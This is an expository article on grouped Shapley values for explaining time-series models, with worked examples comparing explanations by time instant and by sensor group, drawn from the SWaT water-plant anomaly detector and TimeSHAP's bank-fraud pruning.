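# Grouped Shapley Values for Time-Series Models: Explaining by Time Instant or by Feature Group

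## What is being explained, and what is a Shapley value?

Grouped Shapley values explain a machine-learning model's output for one particular input. They split the output among groups of input values, giving each group a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. The splitting rule comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how people who earn something together might divide it. In a time series (measurements taken over time, like sensor logs or a heart trace), a group can hold everything the model received at a single moment or everything a single sensor reported over a stretch of time.

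### A model that reads a window

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working water plant that researchers use to test defences against cyberattacks. Its 51 sensors and actuators each log a value every second. In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) trained a neural network on those logs to detect tampering. The network takes in ten seconds of data at once, returns a probability that something is wrong, and raises an alarm if that probability is above 0.5.

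Seven of the 51 devices never changed their reading, so the researchers dropped them. Of the remaining 44, 25 give continuous readings, such as a water level or a flow rate. The other 19 have discrete states, such as a valve being open or shut, and each state becomes its own yes-or-no input. That makes 69 numbers per second, or 690 over the ten seconds.

The model's *window* is the block of input it reads at once. We can picture it as a table with time running from left to right. Each column is an *instant*, which holds the values of all the measured variables at one time step. Each row is a *channel*, which follows one variable over the whole window. Each *cell* holds the value of one channel at one instant. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) write the general case as a function f that takes a grid X of T instants by D channels and returns a single number, f(X). For the water plant,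 T is 10 and D is 69.

We want to explain one output of the network for one window. Suppose the network returns 0.90, and the operator wants to know what in the window's 690 cells produced that output. The answer will describe the network, and may not be true of the plant. If the network raised the alarm for a silly reason, a good explanation should show that.

### Splitting what a group earns

A cooperative game has a set of *players* and a *value function* v that assigns a number to every *coalition*, or subset of players. The number v(S) is what coalition S can earn by itself. Player i's *marginal contribution* to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins.

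But a player's marginal contribution depends on which players are already in the coalition. Shapley (1967) gives an example with gloves in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. Each player owns one glove, a pair sells for $1, and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose one player owns a left glove and two own right gloves. An owner of a right glove adds $1 to a coalition that has only the left glove, but adds nothing to one that already has a pair.

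Lloyd Shapley's solution, first published in 1953, averages over every order in which the coalition could form. The players arrive one at a time, with all orders equally likely, and each is credited with the amount their arrival adds to the total. A player's *Shapley value* is the average of that credit. In the glove market, the left-hand owner earns the dollar unless they arrive first, so their value is 2/3. Each right-hand owner earns it in only one of the six orders (left glove, then them, then their rival), so their value is 1/6. Two players who can substitute for each other each get little credit, which matters a good deal for time series.

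Written out for a set N of n players, the value of player i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where |S| is the number of players in S. The bracket is the marginal contribution, and the fraction in front of it is just the random line-up in disguise. For the players of S to arrive before i and everyone else after, the early ones can come in |S|! orders and the late ones in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, out of n! orders altogether. So the fraction is the probability that i finds exactly S in the room. With three players it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one member, and 1/3 for the coalition with both of the others. Each size of coalition therefore gets the same total weight, and one can equally well compute the value by averaging within each size first and then across sizes.

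Why this average and not some other? Because it is the only rule with four properties that people tend to want from a fair division. Under efficiency, the values add up to the whole amount there is to divide, with nothing left over. Symmetry means that two players who make the same difference to every coalition receive the same value. A null player, one who never changes the total, receives zero. Additivity concerns two games with the same players: if one adds the two value functions together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of their values in the separate ones. (For a model whose output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, this means one can explain the two parts separately and add the results.)

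### Turning a prediction into a game

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used Shapley values to explain predictions as early as 2010, but the approach became popular after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented it under the name SHAP. In this setting, the players are parts of the input, and the value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the parts in S are known.

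A trained network cannot take a table with holes in it, so something has to fill the gaps. The usual filler is a *background*, a set of reference samples, most often from the training data. To find v(S), one keeps the real values of the inputs in S, overwrites all the others with values from a background sample, and runs the model on the resulting hybrid. One then does the same with each of the other background samples and averages the outputs:

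$$v(S)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\;b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the kept inputs, $b^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ for the replacements from the k-th background sample, and K for the number of samples. Franco de la Peña and colleagues used 500 background windows from the plant's history, about 12% of them recorded during attacks, so computing a single v(S) takes 500 runs of the network. A different background would change the results, sometimes greatly.

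The value of the empty coalition, which keeps nothing, is the model's average output over the background, and the value of the full coalition, which keeps everything, is the actual prediction. By efficiency, the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus that average.

A toy version of the plant shows the arithmetic. Say it has only two channels, a tank level and a valve, and that each is one player. The network's average output is 0.10. With the real tank level and a background valve it returns 0.30 on average, and with the real valve and a background tank level it returns 0.20. With both real, it returns 0.90. There are two possible orders of arrival:

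| Order | Tank level adds | Valve adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tank level first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Valve first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.80, which is exactly the gap between 0.90 and 0.10. Two simpler methods give the wrong total. Removing each channel separately from the full input lowers the output by 0.70 and 0.60, or 1.30 in all. Adding each channel separately to the empty input raises it by 0.20 and 0.10, or 0.30 in all. Both totals are wrong because 0.50 of the output appears only when both channels are real (perhaps the tank is rising *while* the valve is shut, and neither fact is alarming alone). The removal method counts that 0.50 twice, the adding method leaves it out, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each channel.

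Two players make four coalitions, ten make 1,024, and every further player doubles the count, so most software estimates the values instead of computing them. The best-known estimator is KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, which treats the Shapley values as the coefficients of a linear regression. Each coalition is one data point, and the regression tries to match v(S) with a constant plus the coefficients of the players in S. It weights each coalition by $\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$, which favours coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten players, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the regression must match those two exactly. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it is fitted to all coalitions. KernelSHAP saves time by fitting it to a random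 sample of coalitions, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe refinements in *shapr*, including drawing each coalition together with its complement, that match the accuracy of the standard version with 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

### The trouble with one player per cell

The theory allows every cell in a window to be a player, but the water plant's window would then have 10 × 69 = 690 players and 2⁶⁹⁰ coalitions, a number with 208 digits. Exact calculation is infeasible for this window and even for much smaller ones. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) put the practical limit at one or two dozen features, and in *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) call the cell-by-cell task intractable even for a small grid.

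The remaining option is to sample coalitions. On its automatic setting, the standard SHAP software draws 3,428 of them for the plant's window, or about five data points for each of the 690 unknowns. With 500 background windows, even this sample requires about 1.7 million runs of the network to explain ten seconds of data.

Shapley values for individual cells can still be approximated when the window is modest and the model is fast. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) treats every cell as a player. Its weather data has 24 hourly steps and 14 measurements, so 336 cells. The method starts from a fully masked window, restores the cells one by one in a random order, and records the change at each step. Since the weights in Shapley's formula are the probabilities of a random order, the average of these changes over many orders converges to the true values. One order takes 337 model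 runs, because the method fills the gaps with a single average value per measurement rather than hundreds of samples. It divides up the forecast's error, whereas most other methods divide up the forecast itself. In a test on artificial data, a graphics card completed about 111,000 runs of a small network in half a second, and the method found the two short stretches of time that the researchers had planted as the only useful ones.

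Even with sampling, 690 values are hard to read, and for time series they tend to be very small. A tank's level barely moves from one second to the next, so its ten cells are nearly interchangeable, like the right-hand gloves, and none gets much credit. If ten interchangeable cells contribute 0.50 together, symmetry gives each one 0.05. Jullum and colleagues describe the same effect for dependent features in general, where a joint contribution breaks up into many small values and the reader has to know which features go together to make sense of it. Kim and Park similarly object that, in windows, a pattern running across several variables ends up scattered over many cells. Small values are also harder to estimate, because telling two cells apart requires an even smaller sampling error.

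Summing cell values by device afterwards may not identify the right device, as one attack on the water plant suggests. The intruders tampered with a sensor called AIT504. When Franco de la Peña and colleagues summed the cell values for each device, AIT504 got 17.8% of the credit, while two sensors that nobody had touched got 17.9% and 17.7%. When they treated each device as one player from the start, AIT504 got 91.7%. Some of that difference may be noise from the small sample of coalitions, so it is weak evidence about cell values in general, but an operator could not have told from the summed values which of the three sensors to check. Zhao and colleagues estimate cell values much more carefully, but even they don't ask readers to interpret the cells one at a time. They average the absolute cell values into curves over time, and on real data most of those curves were nearly flat.

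Shapley's formula takes the players as given, so someone has to choose them before the calculation starts. A player can be any part of the window that can be kept or masked as a whole, such as a cell, a column, a row, or several rows together. Whatever the choice, the values add up to the same gap between the prediction and the average, and all four properties hold. With one player per column, the plant's 690 players shrink to ten and its coalitions to 1,024. The right choice depends on what the operator wants to know, such as when an attack began or which valve to inspect.

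## How are the two games defined and computed?

The water plant's window is a table with ten columns, one per instant, and 69 rows, one per channel. An analyst can divide it into players by column or by row. In the *time-instant game*, each column is a player, so a window of T instants has T players. In the *feature-group game*, each player is a group of one or more rows, so g groups give g players. In both games, every cell belongs to exactly one player.

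To get the value of a group, Jullum and colleagues put groups where single features stood in Shapley's formula. For groups G₁ to G_g, the *grouped Shapley value* of group G_i is

$$\phi_{G_i}=\sum_{S\subseteq \mathcal{G}\setminus\{G_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(g-|S|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{G_i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here 𝒢 is the set of all groups, S is a set of groups, and |S| is the number of groups in S, not the number of cells. The rest of the formula is unchanged. It also covers the time-instant game if each G_i is a column and g equals T.

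The formula counts groups, so a group's size does not affect its chance of coming early in the random ordering. In the water plant, the reverse-osmosis stage has 12 active devices and the final distribution stage has two. If each stage is one player, the two stages are equally likely to come first.

A player in time can also be longer than one instant. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas explain a neural network that estimates a customer's risk of mortgage default from a daily record of their bank balance. One player per day would create too many coalitions to compute, so they split the record into four quarters, which make only 16 coalitions. The explanation can then show how much the third quarter contributed, but not how much a particular week in it did.

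### Masking columns and masking rows

The value function needs a rule for building each coalition's hybrid input, and Bento and colleagues give one for each game. They write the window as a grid X with one row per channel and one column per instant (which they call an "event"). A second grid B of the same shape holds the background. In their version, each row of B repeats that channel's average over the training data.

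A list z of ones and zeros describes the coalition, with a 1 for each player that keeps its real values. D_z is the square matrix with z along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. The two masking functions are

$$h^{\text{instant}}(z)=X D_z+B\,(I-D_z)\qquad\qquad h^{\text{channel}}(z)=D_z X+(I-D_z)\,B$$

Multiplying by D_z on the right zeroes out columns, and multiplying on the left zeroes out rows. The second term in each formula fills in the zeroed entries with values from the background.

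Take a window with two channels and three instants:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}3&5&8\\2&2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}4&4&4\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

To keep only the last instant, we set z = (0, 0, 1) and use the first function. To keep only the first channel, we set z = (1, 0) and use the second:

$$h^{\text{instant}}(0,0,1)=\begin{pmatrix}4&4&8\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad h^{\text{channel}}(1,0)=\begin{pmatrix}3&5&8\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

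If a player consists of several channels, their rows simply share the same entry on the diagonal.

Bento and colleagues write that, in their implementation, the two explanations differ only in the masking function. Sampling, weighting and regression are the same for both, so an analyst who has built one explanation can build the other with almost no extra programming.

Other software makes the same switch with a setting. In Captum, a library of explanation methods for neural networks, *Shapley Value Sampling* accepts a "feature mask", a grid of whole numbers laid over the input. Cells with the same number enter the coalition together. Numbering the cells by column gives the time-instant game, and numbering them by row gives the feature-group game. Captum returns a full grid in which every cell carries the value of its whole group, though, so adding up a column of the water plant's grid gives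 69 times the right answer.

For forecasting models, the *shapr* package has a switch called `group_lags`. A *lag* is an earlier value of a variable that the model uses as input, so the lags of one variable make up one row of the window. According to Norsk Regnesentral's *Explain a forecast from time series models with dependence-aware (conditional/observational) Shapley values*, all the lags of a variable form one group when the switch is on, and each lag gets its own explanation when it is off.

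### Why both explanations have the same total

The two games have almost no coalitions in common. For example, if the plant's last three seconds are real and the first seven come from the background, every device switches from background to real values at the same moment. No coalition of devices can produce that window.

But the two games do share their end points. If no player keeps its values, both masking functions return B. If every player does, both return X. The empty coalition therefore has the same value in both games, and so does the full one. By efficiency,

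$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_t=\sum_{i=1}^{g}\phi_{G_i}=f(X)-v(\varnothing)$$

If that difference is 0.80, the ten instants have 0.80 to divide among them, and so do the 44 devices.

This holds only if both games use the same background. Bento and colleagues mask with a single average grid, so their v(∅) is the model's output for that artificial input. Franco de la Peña and colleagues instead average the model's outputs over 500 recorded windows. These methods can give different values of v(∅), so the two games' explanations can have different totals if each game uses a different method.

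Estimated values may also miss the total slightly, depending on the estimator. KernelSHAP's values always add up, even when it has seen few coalitions, because its regression has to match the two end points. Methods that add the players in random orders have the same guarantee, because each order leads step by step from v(∅) to v(N). ShaTS draws a separate sample for each player, and nothing forces those separate estimates to sum to the right number. (A correct sum is no proof of accuracy, either. A badly undersampled KernelSHAP explanation adds up perfectly.)

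### From cells to devices and stages

In ShaTS, Franco de la Peña and colleagues offer three ways to form the players, called grouping strategies. *Temporal* grouping treats each instant as a player, *feature* grouping treats each input row as a player, and *multi-feature* grouping combines several related rows into one player. They apply multi-feature grouping to the water plant twice, once with one player per device and once with one player per treatment stage.

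A device can need several rows because each discrete state is an input of its own, an arrangement called *one-hot encoding*. A valve has one row for "open" and one for "shut", and exactly one of them is 1 at any moment. The plant's 19 discrete devices take up 44 rows in this way. (By coincidence, 44 is also the total number of active devices.)

If each of those rows were a separate player, some coalitions would produce impossible inputs. Suppose the valve is open, so its inputs are (1, 0), and in the background window it is shut, (0, 1). A coalition that keeps only the "open" row gives the network (1, 1), which means both open and shut, and one that keeps only the "shut" row gives (0, 0), which means neither. Such inputs never appeared in training, so the network's output for them is weak evidence of how it treats real valves. If both rows belong to one player, they change together, and the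 valve is always in a possible state.

The credit would also be hard to interpret. Each row fully determines the other, so the formula would split the valve's effect between two inputs that mean the same thing to an engineer. Jullum and colleagues recommend grouped Shapley values for one-hot inputs in general, including those in tables with no time dimension.

The time-instant game avoids impossible states without any special care, since all 69 inputs of an instant enter together.

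### What an exact answer costs

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every coalition. At 500 runs of the network for each one, the plant's possible games compare as follows.

| Each player is | Players | Coalitions | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a treatment stage | 6 | 64 | 32,000 |
| an instant | 10 | 1,024 | 512,000 |
| a device | 44 | 17.6 trillion | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| a cell | 690 | 5.1 × 10²⁰⁷ | 2.6 × 10²¹⁰ |

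Zhao and colleagues' small network ran about 220,000 times a second on a graphics card. At that speed, the stage explanation would take about a seventh of a second, the instant explanation a little over two seconds, and the device explanation more than a thousand years. Grouping therefore makes exact calculation easy for stages and instants, but devices still need sampling.

A longer window adds players only to the time-instant game, and extra channels add players only to the feature-group game, so which game takes less computation depends on the shape of the window. The heart recordings in Kim and Park have 1,000 instants and 12 leads. An explanation by lead has 4,096 coalitions, few enough to compute them all, while an explanation by instant has 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The gap is smaller for their stock-market windows, which have 20 days and 11 variables, giving about a million coalitions by day and 2,048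 by variable.

Their timing test gives a rough check on how sampling time grows with the number of players. On data from an electricity transformer, with 128 instants and seven variables, they ran TimeSHAP with one player per instant and their own method with an average of about 24 players. Raising the sampling budget from 10 to 50 added 1.60 seconds to TimeSHAP's time and 0.30 seconds to the other method's. TimeSHAP's increase was 5.3 times as large, and it had 5.4 times as many players, so in this test the time added per unit of budget was nearly proportional to the number of players.

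The amount of computation also depends on how the software enumerates the coalitions. Captum's exact mode runs through every possible order of the players, which takes over 36 million steps for ten instants, even though there are only 1,024 distinct coalitions. Its documentation recommends that mode for fewer than about seven players and mentions a plan to add a version that evaluates each coalition only once.

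### Sampling by coalition size

ShaTS estimates its values by *stratified sampling*, which divides a population into layers and samples each of them separately. The layers here are coalition sizes, which all carry the same total weight in Shapley's formula:

$$\phi_{G_i}=\frac{1}{g}\sum_{j=0}^{g-1}\phi_{G_i}^{\,j}$$

where $\phi_{G_i}^{\,j}$ is the average amount that G_i adds to a coalition of j other groups. ShaTS estimates each of these averages from a random sample of coalitions of that size. This guards against a sample that happens to contain too many large coalitions or too many small ones.

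With a budget of m coalitions for a player, the number that ShaTS draws of size j is

$$m_j=\min\left\{\left\lfloor\frac{m\,(j+1)^{2/3}}{\sum_{k=0}^{g}(k+1)^{2/3}}\right\rfloor,\ \binom{g-1}{j}\right\}$$

The first term gives larger coalitions a bigger share of the budget. This makes sense if a player's effect varies more in large coalitions, which may or may not be true of a given neural network. The second term caps the number of coalitions ShaTS draws of each size at the number that exist.

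Franco de la Peña and colleagues set m to 20 times the number of players, which gives 880 for the devices, 200 for the instants and 120 for the stages. They used sampling for all three because they considered that exact calculation required too much computation for real-time use.

Sampling was clearly unavoidable for the devices. Of the roughly 960 billion coalitions of 20 devices that leave out a given device, the formula samples 19. Such a small sample can still be useful, because the error of an average depends on the sample size and on how much the contributions vary, and hardly at all on the population size. Nineteen draws are enough for a device that adds about the same amount to almost any coalition, but the estimate will be rougher for a device that matters only when one particular other device is present.

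For the stages, though, sampling is pointless. Only 32 coalitions leave out a given stage, well below the budget of 120, so the caps take effect at every coalition size. ShaTS therefore draws all 32, and its "approximate" value is exact. Full enumeration would give the same values with less work, because the 64 coalitions of the stage game can be reused for all six stages.

The case for sampling is weak even for the ten instants. Each instant has 512 coalitions that exclude it, and after the caps the formula gives a sample size of 121. Each draw needs two values of v, one with the instant and one without, so the ten instants need 2,420 values in total, although the game has only 1,024 coalitions. A program that stores results to avoid repeats would still compute about 880 coalitions on average, and computing all 1,024 would take only a little more work and give the exact Shapley values.

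The number of coalitions can also be chosen during the computation. In *shapr*, Jullum and colleagues start with a small sample, estimate the uncertainty of the Shapley values, and add coalitions until it falls below a threshold. In their example, a model of daily bicycle rentals with seven features, the procedure stopped after 90 of the 128 coalitions. This saves little computation with so few players. The approach is more useful for a case like the 44 devices, where nobody knows in advance how many coalitions will be enough.

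### Can it keep up with the plant?

The plant produces new readings every second, so an explanation that takes longer than a second will fall behind them. Franco de la Peña and colleagues ran two timing tests against that limit on a workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card. In both, they compared ShaTS, using one player per device, with KernelSHAP, using one player per cell and then summing the cell values by device.

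The first test varied the number of coalitions from 500 to 8,000 and the number of background windows from 10 to 320. ShaTS always stayed within the card's memory and took less than a second in most settings. KernelSHAP missed the one-second limit more often and frequently ran out of memory on the card. At the largest setting, which involves 2.56 million hybrid windows of 690 numbers each, it also ran out of ordinary memory.

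The second test fixed the number of coalitions at 2,000 and the background at 40 windows, and varied the window length. The researchers trained a separate network for each of eight lengths, from 2 to 60 instants, and explained 100 windows with each. As the windows got longer, KernelSHAP soon exceeded the one-second limit. ShaTS took nearly the same time at every length, because a longer window gives each device more cells but leaves the number of devices at 44.

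The comparison favours KernelSHAP in that it ignores the quality of the answers, which would have been poor for longer windows. A window of 30 instants has 2,070 cells, so from that length on KernelSHAP was fitting more unknowns than it had data points. But some of the speed difference comes from the implementation, because KernelSHAP does its Shapley calculations on the main processor and runs only the network on the graphics card. The two tests show that the feature-group game is practical in real time, but they don't measure how much of the gain comes from grouping alone.

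The curve is also flat only for the feature-group game. With one player per instant, a 60-second window has 60 players and about 10¹⁸ coalitions, and each additional second adds another value to estimate.

### Pruning a long history

TimeSHAP comes from work on bank fraud, where long windows are normal. Bento and colleagues explain a model that processes a bank account's history one event at a time and estimates the chance that a thief has taken over the account. An event is a login, a payment or a change to the account's settings. In a sample of 1,000 histories that the model had flagged, the median length was 138.5 events and the longest was 2,187.

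The software draws up to 32,000 coalitions for each explanation. That covers every coalition for up to about 15 players, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768. For a history of 139 events, it covers about one coalition in 2 × 10³⁷.

Most of the old events hardly affect the output, however, so there is little to gain from a separate value for each. The *pruning* algorithm looks for a point in the history before which everything can count as one player. It works backwards from the present:

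1. Cut the history just before the latest event. Everything earlier is the old block, and the latest event is the recent block.
2. Treat the two blocks as the only players and compute the old block's exact Shapley value. With two players there are only four coalitions:

$$w_{\text{old}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{old})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{both})-v(\text{recent})\bigr]$$

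3. If the size of that value, ignoring its sign, is below a chosen tolerance η, stop. The old block becomes a single player, and every event after the cut remains a player of its own.
4. Otherwise, move the cut one event further into the past and repeat. If no cut passes the test, leave the history as it is.

Suppose the model returns 0.84 for a full history and 0.02 when everything is masked. At some cut, the old block alone gives 0.03 and the recent block alone gives 0.82. The old block's Shapley value is then the average of 0.01 (0.03 − 0.02) and 0.02 (0.84 − 0.82), or 0.015. With a tolerance of 0.025, the algorithm stops at this cut.

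The search takes few runs of the model because the empty and full coalitions are the same for every cut. Each new cut takes only two more runs, so a history of 139 events needs at most 278. Lumping i events into one player then divides the number of coalitions by 2^(i−1). For one account in the study with 286 events, pruning left nine recent events plus the old block, which makes ten players and 1,024 coalitions.

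Bento and colleagues tried five tolerances on the 1,000 flagged histories. They explained the events ten times at each tolerance to see how much the estimates varied. The last column gives the *relative standard deviation*, which is the standard deviation of the repeated estimates divided by their average.

| Tolerance η | Median length | Longest | Short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
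|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.0075 | 27 | 1,376 | 32.7% | 1.17 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

They chose 0.025 to balance detail and reliability. It cuts the median history to about a tenth of its length and raises the share with exact values from 10% to 58.3%.

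Even with pruning, the estimates are not very reliable. Repeated estimates of an event's value typically varied by more than the value itself without pruning, and by about as much as the value at the chosen tolerance. Events with values close to zero probably inflate this figure, because the spread is divided by the average value. An exact calculation returns the same answer every time, so all of the remaining spread must come from the 41.7% of histories that are not calculated exactly. For those, an analyst would do well to run the explanation more than once before relying on it. Pruning barely shortens some histories, and the longest still has 1,130 players.

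Pruning can also hide important events because the test uses the old block's total. Two old events that push the output strongly in opposite directions could leave a total near zero. The algorithm stops at the first cut that passes, so it would group both events together without testing earlier cuts. A suitable tolerance also depends on the size of the score. The fraud model's output runs from 0 to 1, and a tolerance of 0.025 is small beside a score of 0.84 but would be large beside a score of 0.05. Wherever the cut falls, the old block remains a player in the game, so the values still add up to the full difference between the prediction and the starting point.

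The TimeSHAP package from Bento and colleagues can also save time with recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry forward a running summary called the *hidden state*. If the model returns its hidden state along with its score, TimeSHAP can use it, and the documentation strongly recommends this for speed. A pruned block is always either entirely real or entirely masked, so there are only two possible summaries of the distant past. A program can compute each of them once and start every later run from one of them.

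None of this speeds up the feature-group game, where each player is one feature across the whole history. One account in the study had 47 events and more than 2,000 cells, so the model must use at least 43 features per event. That makes at least 8.8 trillion coalitions, however short the history is. TimeSHAP therefore has to estimate the feature explanation by sampling for every account, even when it can compute the event explanation exactly.

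## What can each grouping show, and what does it hide?

The two games have the same total but can divide it very differently. They differ in how they treat effects that need several cells at once, such as an alarm that depends on a valve being shut while a tank is full. Game theorists track these effects by splitting the output into pieces and assigning each piece to the exact set of cells that produces it.

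### Dividends

In the toy plant, the tank level alone added 0.20, the valve alone added 0.10, and the two together added another 0.50. Those three numbers are the game's *Harsanyi dividends*, named after the economist John Harsanyi. A set's dividend is the part of the output that appears only when the whole set is present. To find it, we take the set's gain over the fully masked input and subtract the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it:

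$$\Delta(R)=v(R)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{\varnothing\neq Q\subsetneq R}\Delta(Q)$$

For the tank and valve together, that is 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.50.

The output for any coalition is v(∅) plus the dividends of all the sets it contains. Harsanyi proved in 1959 that every game has exactly one such breakdown, a result that *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) uses to divide subscription money among artists. The result also holds for a neural network with masked inputs. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes each dividend of a network as an AND relationship between the inputs in its set, because masking any one of them removes the whole dividend.

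Dividends can be negative. Suppose either of two sensors can trigger an alarm worth 1 on its own. Each sensor then has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −1, which corrects for counting the same alarm twice.

The water plant's window has 2⁶⁹⁰ − 1 dividends, too many to list. Most of them may hardly matter, since *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) cites evidence that nearly all the interactions in most deep networks are close to zero, and that a few large ones roughly reproduce the output. We can still work out what happens to any one dividend without listing them all.

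An ordinary Shapley calculation divides a set's dividend equally among its members, a rule that *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) derives from additivity. The tank level gets its own 0.20 plus half of the pair's 0.50, for a total of 0.45. The valve gets its own 0.10 plus the other half, for a total of 0.35. We found the same values earlier by averaging over the orders of arrival.

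### What happens to a dividend when the players are groups

Game theorists call a game between groups a *quotient game*. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which the value of a coalition of groups is the value of all their members together. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) applies the same construction to predictive models. The time-instant game and the feature-group game are both quotient games on the same cells.

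Take a single set of cells R with dividend Δ(R), and say that R *touches* a group if at least one of its cells lies in that group. We can derive each group's share from the four properties of the Shapley value:

1. A coalition of groups earns Δ(R) only if it includes every group that R touches. If one is missing, at least one cell of R is masked and the piece disappears.
2. A group that R does not touch makes no difference to this piece, so it gets nothing.
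3. The groups that R does touch are interchangeable, since the piece needs all of them. By symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency the shares add up to Δ(R).
4. By additivity, a group's value is the sum of its shares over all sets R.

If k(R) is the number of groups that R touches, the value of group G is therefore

$$\phi_G=\sum_{R\,:\,R\cap G\neq\varnothing}\frac{\Delta(R)}{k(R)}$$

The number of cells R has in each group does not affect how its dividend is split. If R has nine cells in one device and one in another, each device still gets half.

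When an interaction lies entirely within one player, that player gets the whole dividend. If the alarm depends on a pump running while a valve is shut in the same second, that second gets the whole dividend in the time-instant game, while the pump and the valve get half each in the feature-group game. If the alarm instead depends on a tank being low at the start of the window and high at the end, the tank gets the whole dividend in the feature-group game, while the two seconds get half each in the time-instant game.

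With larger groups, more interactions fall within a single group, but they are located less precisely. A single group covering the entire window would receive the total attribution and explain nothing. Jullum and colleagues concede that grouping can "disguise single feature contributions of interest", though they think the benefits far outweigh this risk when there are many features.

### A worked example

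The small models from here on are made up, and their values are calculated from the formula, not measured on trained networks. In all of them, every real value is 1 and every background value is 0. A product of cells then equals 1 if the coalition keeps all of them and 0 otherwise, so the dividend of each term is its coefficient.

Take a window with two channels, a and b, and three instants, and write a₃ for channel a at instant 3. The model is

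$$f=2a_3+6a_1a_3b_3$$

Its output is 8 for the real window and 0 for the fully masked one. It has two dividends:

| Term | Dividend | Instants touched | Channels touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a₃ | 2 | 3 | a |
| 6a₁a₃b₃ | 6 | 1 and 3 | a and b |

The interaction has three cells, but they lie in only two instants and only two channels, so each game splits the 6 in half:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac{6}{2}=3\qquad \phi_2=0\qquad \phi_3=2+\tfrac{6}{2}=5$$

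$$\phi_a=2+\tfrac{6}{2}=5\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac{6}{2}=3$$

We can check the instant values by adding the instants one at a time in each possible order. Instant 2 always adds 0, so only the order of instants 1 and 3 matters. If instant 1 comes first, it adds 0 and instant 3 then adds 8. If instant 3 comes first, it adds 2 and instant 1 then adds 6. The average is 3 for instant 1 and 5 for instant 3.

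Both explanations are correct but leave out a lot. The instant values don't show that only channel a matters at instant 1, or that instant 1 contributes nothing without instant 3. The channel values don't show that channel b matters only at the last instant. An analyst with both sets of values still couldn't tell that 6 of the 8 units depend on a combination.

A model with no interactions can produce the same values. The model 3b₁ + 5a₃ gives instants 1, 2 and 3 the values 3, 0 and 5, and channels a and b the values 5 and 3. But it uses channel b at instant 1, while the original uses it at instant 3. Masking instant 1 also lowers the original's output from 8 to 2, but lowers the other model's output only to 5.

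The even split is a choice. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a wider family of rules, the *Harsanyi set*, which can divide each interaction's dividend among its members in any proportions. For example, a rule could give the whole dividend to the interaction's latest instant, on the grounds that the pattern was incomplete until then. The instants would receive 0, 0 and 8, which also add up to the correct total. Instant 1 gets 3 because the Shapley value treats the members of an interaction as equals, and no experiment on the model could show that 3 is its "true" effect.

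To divide the output among groups, an analyst has to treat every group as a single player. Merging the cells of only one channel and leaving the other cells separate gives the *Merge Shapley value*, which Kępczyński and Skibski study in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025). It weights a dividend by 1/(t − q + 1), where t is the number of cells in the set and q is the number of those in the merged group. In the example, merging channel a still gives 5, but merging channel b gives only 2, because b now shares the interaction with two separate cells, a₁ and a₃. These values add up to 7 instead of 8, so an analyst can't present channel values computed this way as a division of the output.

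### Evidence in opposite cells

Even when a model has no interactions, the two explanations together may not locate the evidence. Compare these models:

$$f=a_1+b_2\qquad\qquad g=a_2+b_1$$

In both models, instants 1 and 2 each get a value of 1, and so do channels a and b. But the first model uses channel a at instant 1 and channel b at instant 2, while the second uses channel b at instant 1 and channel a at instant 2, so they have no relevant cells in common.

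If a model only adds up the effects of single cells, the instant values are the column totals of the table of cell effects, and the channel values are its row totals. Many different tables have the same totals. With one player per device, the water plant's two explanations contain 10 + 44 = 54 numbers, of which only 53 are independent because both sets have the same sum. These are too few to determine the separate effects of all 440 combinations of device and second.

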